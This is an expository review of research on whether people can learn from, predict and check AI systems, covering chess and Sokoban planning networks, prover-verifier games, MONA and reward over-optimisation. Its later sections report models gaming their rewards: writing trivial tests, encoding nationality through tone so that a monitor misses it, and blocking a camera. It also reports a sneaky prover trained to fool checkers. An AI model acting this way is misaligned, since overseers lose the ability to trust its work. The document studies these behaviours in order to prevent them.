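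People who learned merging before sorting became better at sorting. Some of them rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies without being taught them. Participants who had also seen the explanations of merging shifted towards more effective sorting strategies. The sorting task was the same for everyone, so the order of the lessons changed how much of it people could learn. This supports Michie's preference for stages with their own goals more directly than the results on family relations did. It also means the same strategy can be inside or outside the cognitive window, depending on what people already know.

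In these trials, experts had to write templates for each new task to turn the program's rules into readable explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write the explanations instead. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the parts that could be faulty in half. With eight such parts, a test that separates them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that singles out one of them yields only 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored participants by how much information their chosen test would yield. They then checked whether people could use the strategy to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

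The analysis covered 144 participants. Forty learned from practice alone, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ reliably on any of the three tasks. But language models acting as judges had rated the model-written explanations above both hand-made templates and answers from a single model.

The short expert explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first attempt, those who read these explanations scored clearly higher on circuits than both other groups. The researchers looked for this pattern after the planned analysis had found nothing, so it needs to be tested in a new trial. They suggest that the model-written explanations contained more than the task required. If so, reading an explanation may take more effort than working the problem out, as in the Island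 Game.

The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may write better ones. But the judges' ratings were unreliable in another way. The researchers found that some of the most highly rated explanations of how to divide the suspects made a critical error by ignoring the structure of the circuit, so people who relied on the ratings would have taught others a wrong method.

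*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes applying Michie's ultra-strong standard to AI systems that make scientific discoveries. Language models can give persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached a conclusion, so the paper recommends testing whether people can use an explanation correctly. Such a test measures learning, so it would detect a useless explanation but not one that teaches a sound method while misreporting the system's own reasoning.

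### Concepts from AlphaZero

The programs in these trials learned strategies simple enough to write as rules. AlphaZero doesn't produce rules, and its search isn't limited to human scale. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

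They treated a concept as a reason for preferring one plan to another. For a given position, AlphaZero's search yields a preferred line of play and other lines that it explored and rated lower. The researchers ran the positions in these lines through AlphaZero's network and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

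v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line)

at every step of the two lines. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If three activations are 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 4 in the rejected one, the weights 1, 0 and 0 satisfy the condition, because 5 is more than 1. Among the weights that satisfy it, the researchers chose those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and leaves out irrelevant activations. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

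They tested a version of the method on positions they had labelled with known concepts. The weights satisfied the condition in 99% of new cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic concepts and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. For the simplest concepts, about ten examples were often enough.

To find ideas likely to be advanced, the researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Many of the candidate ideas were still familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them.

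The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil. This version chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained the pupil to imitate the finished program on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the concept was useful, the pupil improved faster on the test positions after training on the concept's positions than after training on random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

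The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more closely than those from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that exemplified the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and tried to solve new positions. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the king's side, where most of the play is happening. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and according to its analysis, only this plan keeps its advantage. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after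 the lesson, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

Four people are too few to show how large the effect is. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. The study compares each player's later answers with their earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. It also measures success by agreement with AlphaZero, which doesn't show whether the players went on to win more games. The researchers chose these players because they might be just able to grasp ideas beyond current human knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of what an average club player could learn.

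Even so, this is direct evidence against the view that people can learn only from a system with human-scale search. The researchers limited what they taught rather than AlphaZero's search. Roycroft had to study a whole table, whereas the grandmasters studied a few ideas, each with examples that a program had selected. The grandmasters also learned without verbal explanations like those in the Island Game.

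### Small models and unnoticed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell when a machine is wrong, which the trials above did not, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. Some people had a model with two features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight, but the two models made nearly the same predictions. Some people could see the weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

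People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict for a new apartment, as advocates of small, visible models would hope. But they did not follow the model's good advice more closely than other participants did.

The researchers also included apartments on which the model made large errors, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added a large sum for each bathroom and predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected such errors less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers think that seeing the calculation gave people too much to attend to, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was.

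A person can therefore predict a model's answer exactly and still accept it when it is wrong. To spot the error, people had to compare the answer with what they knew about apartments, and seeing the weights did not help them do that. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms. The model was also far simpler than any policy network.

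### Solutions for a weak checker

Developers can train a system to write solutions that a weaker system can check, instead of limiting the system that solves the problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first found that training a language model only to get the right answer made it more accurate but made its solutions harder to check. People with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging solutions from before the training.

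The remedy is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier. It goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover, in a "helpful" role, earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

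The sneaky role is there to expose the verifier's weak points. If the verifier accepts any solution that sounds confident, the sneaky prover will learn to exploit this, and the next round of training can correct the verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool during training. The researchers then gave the solutions to people under a time limit. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can make a strong system's work easier for people to verify. The researchers already knew the answers to the problems, and they needed those answers to train the verifier and reward the prover.

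The model trained to be checkable gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this difference the legibility tax.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The process that makes honest work easier to verify also produces a model that is better at fooling people. A developer would use only the helpful prover, but someone who receives a clear and convincing solution can't be sure from its clarity which prover wrote it.

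The verifier is the small model in this method. The prover keeps its full size and can use as much computation as before, and the reward changes only what it writes. The verifier's size is a rough stand-in for what a hurried person can follow. A larger verifier could accept solutions that are harder for people to follow, and a very small one might not learn to check anything.

### Partners of unequal strength

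People sometimes have to continue what a program has started when they can't get an explanation from it. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using two forms of chess in which a strong program and a weak player share one side of the board. In the first, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves. In the second, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it.

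In the coin-toss game, a move that safely wins a pawn may be better than one that wins a rook only if the side then finds four exact moves in a row. Suppose the strong program always finds these moves and its partner finds each one 60% of the time. Since a coin toss decides which of them plays each turn, the side finds any one of the moves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

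Hamade and colleagues built chess programs that take a partner's likely moves into account, either in their search or through training. When paired with a weak partner, these programs beat an AlphaZero-type engine that ignored its partner, although they were weaker than that engine at ordinary chess. So a program can give up some strength and become a better partner, but it has to do so by adapting to that partner. Searching less deeply would not by itself identify the positions the partner can handle.

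The weak partners were mostly programs, chiefly versions of Maia. The results therefore show that a strong program can leave positions in which a human-like player does well, but not that a person would anticipate the program's plans or learn from them. Human partners might do better than Maia because they could learn how the program plays over several games, while Maia doesn't adapt.

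## Planning found inside networks that run no search

A policy network may plan ahead even though it runs no search. If it only reacted to the current position, removing search would make a system easier to anticipate, because an observer would never have to consider its later moves. Researchers have tested whether such networks plan by looking inside several of them for traces of future moves.

### Reading and changing activations

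Each layer of a network computes a new set of activations from the previous layer's. To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a very simple program that predicts some fact from them. For example, they might record the activations in thousands of chess positions and train the probe to predict where a piece will land two ply later. If its predictions are accurate in new positions, the activations contain that information. The probe might be working out the answer by itself, so researchers also train one on a network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy.

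A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it detects. Researchers therefore also change some activations in the middle of a forward pass and check whether the output changes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. This network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where information is stored. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

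The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying those for the square where the third ply would land reduced the probability of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third ply or the alteration averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to about 37%.

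One component of the network passes information from the third ply's landing square back to the first's. Setting just one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third ply's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

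This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical puzzles, but it does not show how common look-ahead is in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found traces of the fifth and seventh ply, though the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. How much these later moves mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it had represented both.

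Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the activations of a newer Leela network into features. These are patterns that often correspond to something a player could name, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. The researchers listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to work on candidate moves largely in parallel.

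An observer who could read the network's planned line might still predict the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would have produced. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead also worked in these puzzles, but the solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers were biased toward safer moves. When the researchers edited the activations to weaken this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

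### Plans for pushing boxes

Leela learned from games in which a program searched before every move, so its look-ahead could be a remnant of that search. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a test without this complication. A worker pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no built-in simulator for predicting the results of moves, and it never used a search program, even in training.

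Researchers trained probes to read from the network, for each square, whether the worker would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the worker stand still for the first five steps, the predictions improved during the wait.

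To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without edits, the worker took the short one. The researchers then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the worker towards the longer one. With edits to the last layer, the worker solved the level by the longer route 98.8% of the time, and similar edits for a box's route worked 80.6% of the time. Random edits of the same size succeeded 28% and 4% of the time, respectively.

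In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) read future box movements from a similar network up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the worker sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push. The plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so the detours gave the network extra time to compute. A cap on computation per move would not have stopped this, because the network can get more computation by making harmless moves.

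It is less clear whether this planning counts as search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network gives each complete plan a value and picks the best, though the researchers had low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Groups of activations called path channels mark the direction in which a box or the worker will leave each square. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network thus generates and compares pieces of routes, which comes close to search without an explicit search program. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels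 solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. It has only about 1.3 million parameters, so a small network can contain an optimiser, as the critics of Christiano's minimal-circuit argument expected. Its internal goal differs slightly from the training goal, because the training reward deducted points for every step but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network tends to take short routes only because they connect box and target sooner.

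### How search becomes stored skill

Leela's training builds the results of search into the network's weights. Sandmann and colleagues describe how the network learns to predict the way a search will distribute its rollouts among the legal moves. Suppose the network gives a queen move a probability of 10%, but 600 of 800 rollouts end up on it. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's next estimate for such a position is closer to 75%. The next search starts from this better estimate and can correct it further. After millions of games, the network's first estimate reflects much of what earlier searches found, and it can be used without running a search.

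In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish search every legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores every legal move once and picks the highest, so it looks at most one ply ahead. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data.

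In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues consider grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Online ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games, so Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the term "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. When several moves looked almost certain to win, the Lichess program used Stockfish to choose among them, because the network tended to drift between winning plans without finishing the game.

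In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the same networks played with and without search:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | 1777 | 2470 (400 rollouts a move) |
| Leela's policy network | 2292 | 2858 (400 rollouts a move) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish, which supplied its training data | Not tested | 2711 (a twentieth of a second for each legal move) |

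Without search, AlphaZero was about 700 points weaker and Leela about 570. A cap on search therefore weakens these programs, and the network that learned from Stockfish is still weaker than Stockfish. But some of the difference can be recovered without search. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network further on games against itself, choosing each move in a single forward pass. Its accuracy on puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

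### A skill setting that moves computation deeper

The skill of Ruoss and colleagues' network is fixed by its weights, but Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can raise its level of play without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this input from 700 to 2500 Elo and measured where in the network the computation for certain moves took place.

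The version he used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Litman removed one head at a time and recorded how much the network's score for a given move changed. He then calculated the average layer, weighted by these changes:

causal centre of mass = Σ (layer number × effect of removing its heads) / Σ (effect of removing its heads)

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the centre is (6 + 6)/4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 then rises to 3, the centre moves to (6 + 18)/6 = 4, although the effect of layer 2 hasn't changed.

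The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, forcing the opponent to save the king and lose the queen. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre moved 0.52 layers deeper for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while two deeper heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at the top rating as at the bottom.

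Greater use of specialised pattern detectors at higher ratings is a better explanation for this shift to deeper layers than a longer search. One of the two deeper heads, for instance, seems to detect squares from which a knight could fork two pieces. People plan further ahead as their skill grows, but a layer in the network is a stage of calculation, not a move in the game. If a longer search caused the shift, the shift should be larger for puzzles with longer solutions. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, which are too close to tell apart. For long puzzles without a checkmate, it was 0.10. Even blunders moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper.

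The network runs the same eight layers whether it plays at 700 or 2500, so it uses the same amount of computation. A regulator who measured computation or counted rollouts would see no difference between the weak player and the strong one.

### What is left to inspect

A cap on visible search limits one route to a strong strategy, but it does not remove the results of searches run during training. The Sokoban network learned to plan without any search during training. A designer could also limit the number of layers, which restricts the number of sequential steps of calculation in a forward pass. When Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two layers solved 55% of the test puzzles, those with four solved 41%, and those with eight or more solved about 80%. Such a limit reduces skill, but the researchers did not examine whether it makes a network's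 moves easier to anticipate.

Switching off search also removes a record that people can use. An engine that searches can display the line of play it predicts, and a player who doubts the move can look through that line for a better reply. A policy network returns only a list of moves with probabilities. Schut and colleagues needed the lines from AlphaZero's search to find the ideas they taught to grandmasters.

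Researchers can recover some of this record from the activations, but it takes far more work. Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of puzzles with known solutions to train their probe. Lin and colleagues found that the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 29% in one position because it gave too much weight to a pawn defending its own king. Removing the feature for that pawn raised the probability to 91%. That explanation would help someone check the network's choice, but it took a detailed study of a single position, and many of the network's features remain hard to interpret.

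## Experiments that limit AI planning, optimisation and reasoning length

Neural networks can learn during training to plan without a search program, so limiting their planning may require limiting the training itself. Researchers have tried this, and have also limited how hard a system selects for a high score and how much a language model writes before it answers. Most of these experiments measured whether the system behaved better, and only a few whether people could check it more easily.

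### Rewarding a step before its outcome is known

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. If the reward is a proxy for what the designers want, the system may learn to earn it in ways they would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps. For example, a purchasing program might add a supplier to the approved list in March and send it an inflated payment in June. An auditor who checks only the March step may find nothing wrong.

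Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method meant to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with

reward now + all later rewards

while MONA credits it with

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action led to. If the purchasing program's reward counts completed payments, ordinary reinforcement learning lets the June payment reinforce the March step. Under MONA, the reward for the March step depends only on how useful the overseer thinks a new supplier will be. The program can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer on its own.

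MONA shortens the planning horizon in training, to a single step in its strictest form. It doesn't limit the network's size, its computation or how far ahead it might plan once deployed.

### Writing tests, then code

One of the three tasks that Farquhar and colleagues used has a language model write a program and also the tests for that program:

1. The model reads a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, and writes ten tests. Each test gives an input and the correct output.
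2. A second language model grades the tests. It checks that each one is valid and correct, but not that the tests cover the whole problem.
3. The first model reads the problem and its own tests, and writes the code.
4. A computer runs the code on those tests. The reward is the share of tests passed, minus 0.002 points for every character of code.

Suppose a grader gives full marks to both ten varied tests and ten copies of one trivial test, and the model's code then passes 70% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with the later reward, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA doesn't, so both sets of tests get the same reward and training doesn't favour the trivial ones.

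After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training answered the sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The penalty per character probably encouraged the hack, since a program that does nothing is shorter than one that sorts. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured reward, but MONA did better on independent tests that neither model had seen. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from the optimisation horizon.

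The researchers had told the model to program badly, because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems for training to improve it. A model that is trying to do well might therefore use the hack more often or less often.

### A biased summary and a blocked camera

In the second task, a language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. A monitor reads the summary and penalises any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, but the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

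With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above that limit while the monitor penalised almost nothing. The data favoured Welsh applicants, and the model had learned to describe their finances in a more favourable tone than similar finances of English applicants, then base its decisions on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

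This result also matters for verification, because the monitor had access to everything the model wrote, in ordinary English, and still missed what the summaries conveyed. The researchers found the bias only by testing the system's behaviour, which they did by changing the nationality and comparing decisions.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. An agent with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started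 MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so.

### How short the horizon has to be

The grid is simple enough for the researchers to vary the training horizon from one step to the whole game. As the horizon grew, agents went from failing at the task to solving it as intended, and then to blocking the camera. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough to produce the intended behaviour. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

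The horizon at which hacking began depended on how many steps the hack took. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, a longer horizon was still safe. Designers of a real system won't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to use a low estimate. That length also has no set relation to how far ahead people plan. In the loan task, two steps were enough for a hack, and people can easily plan that far ahead.

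A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the route that looks better after two steps ends badly. For the same reason, they can't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, and then be able to complete the rest.

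How the overseer arrived at its approval mattered as much as the horizon. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and the hack returned. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer in advance, because approval based on results, even simulated ones, brings back the incentive that the short horizon removed.

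### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could read its ten tests and write code that prints the expected answers. If users rate agreement highly, a chatbot can also hack its reward in one step by agreeing with whatever the user believes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

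The overseer can also mistakenly approve of a bad plan, and MONA will then train the agent to follow it. MONA still leaves the agent with an incentive to make each action look good, including by misleading the overseer about it.

An overseer can also make the opposite error and reject a good action, which lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have withheld approval, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned the move. How well MONA can perform therefore depends on the overseer. With perfect approval, it would find the best possible policy, and with approval based on how well an expert would do after each action, it would do at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because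 developers could still notice and correct those systems' hacks.

Heath tested a less idealised overseer. The original grid experiment based its approval on a calculated perfect solution. Heath instead trained simple classifiers to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to hack it. Heath also trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once.

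These results are evidence that agents behave better when trained with a short horizon. The claim that they are also easier to anticipate rests only on argument. If an agent learns only steps whose value an overseer can see, a person with the overseer's knowledge should find its plans less surprising. But the overseers in these experiments were language models and formulas, and nobody asked people to predict a MONA agent's actions or judge its plans.

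### True quality rises, then falls

MONA limits how far ahead an AI is trained to optimise. Developers can also limit optimisation pressure, such as by comparing fewer candidate answers. The theory of best-of-n sampling implies that this helps only if the score has certain kinds of error. Measurements are needed to find out whether real scores have them.

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Testing an optimised system on people is expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against one of these. The smaller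 model's score was the proxy, and the large model's score, called the gold score, served as the measure of true quality.

As selection increased, true quality first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the curve for best-of-n was

true quality = d × (α − βd)

and the curve for reinforcement learning was

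true quality = d × (α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, where true quality is 1. True quality is 0.83 with ten candidates and 0.66 with 60,000. On such a curve, a small cap on the number of candidates loses little quality and avoids the decline.

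A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where true performance peaks, because the proxy score doesn't fall after that point. Finding the peak requires new judgements from people, or from whatever else the proxy is meant to approximate.

Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, gave higher true quality. Making the optimised language model larger hardly changed where true quality peaked or how far the proxy overstated it. Capping selection would therefore have prevented over-optimisation here, but capping the language model's size would not. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and eventually reached a higher peak, so a limit in nats that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

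### How much selection the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. It treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with spread σ, and proves that

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

where K is the divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given question.

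The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which 2pM are relevant on average. Even someone who learned the exact quality of all of these could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so further selection using the same data can't improve on the average by more than that.

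If 2pM is 1,000, the ceiling is 3.7σ, and any divergence above 6.9 nats is wasted or harmful. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 2,700 candidates. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling to only 4.3σ but increases the number of candidates that might be worth comparing about tenfold.

The researchers tested the shape of this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true quality, both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. It fitted clearly better than laws in which quality grows in proportion to the amount of data or its square root.

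As with the planning horizon, the best limit depends on how good the system's information is, not on how many options a person could compare.

### When staying close to the original model fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for diverging from the original model improved true quality no more than stopping training early did. True quality depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, with or without the penalty. But at any given distance, the penalised model had a higher proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality. This would make the proxy more misleading to a developer. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

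Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model and a built-in penalty for divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The models tended to exploit length, a simple feature that often goes with high ratings. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

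Divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of the effect on behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little divergence, and a large change can leave both scores unchanged. The loan task illustrates how this could happen. During ordinary training, the summaries kept the same format of four or five points and much the same content, while their tone was mainly what changed. Nobody reported the divergence, but a reader who compared summaries from before and after training would have seen little difference. Farquhar and colleagues object to the penalty because divergence isn't connected to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise or how surprising it would be.

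Other penalties may work better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves guarantees for a version of best-of-n that uses a different measure of distance and is designed so that drawing more samples does not make the result worse. None of these experiments tested whether people find a less over-optimised answer easier to check.

### Longer reasoning and worse answers

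Current language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can limit its length with a fixed budget or an effort setting, or can penalise length during training. Shortening the chain makes answers worse on many tasks, but not all.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate at every length, so the researchers built five tasks to bring out failures. One task adds irrelevant details, such as a probability, to a trivial counting question. Some models were more likely to use these details in their answers when they had more room to reason. The researchers counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the margins of error didn't overlap. The effect varied by model and task, and in some combinations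 accuracy improved or stayed flat.

The same models showed little decline on an older set of problems that larger models get wrong more often than smaller ones. Larger size and longer reasoning therefore seem to cause different mistakes, so limiting one won't prevent the mistakes caused by the other.

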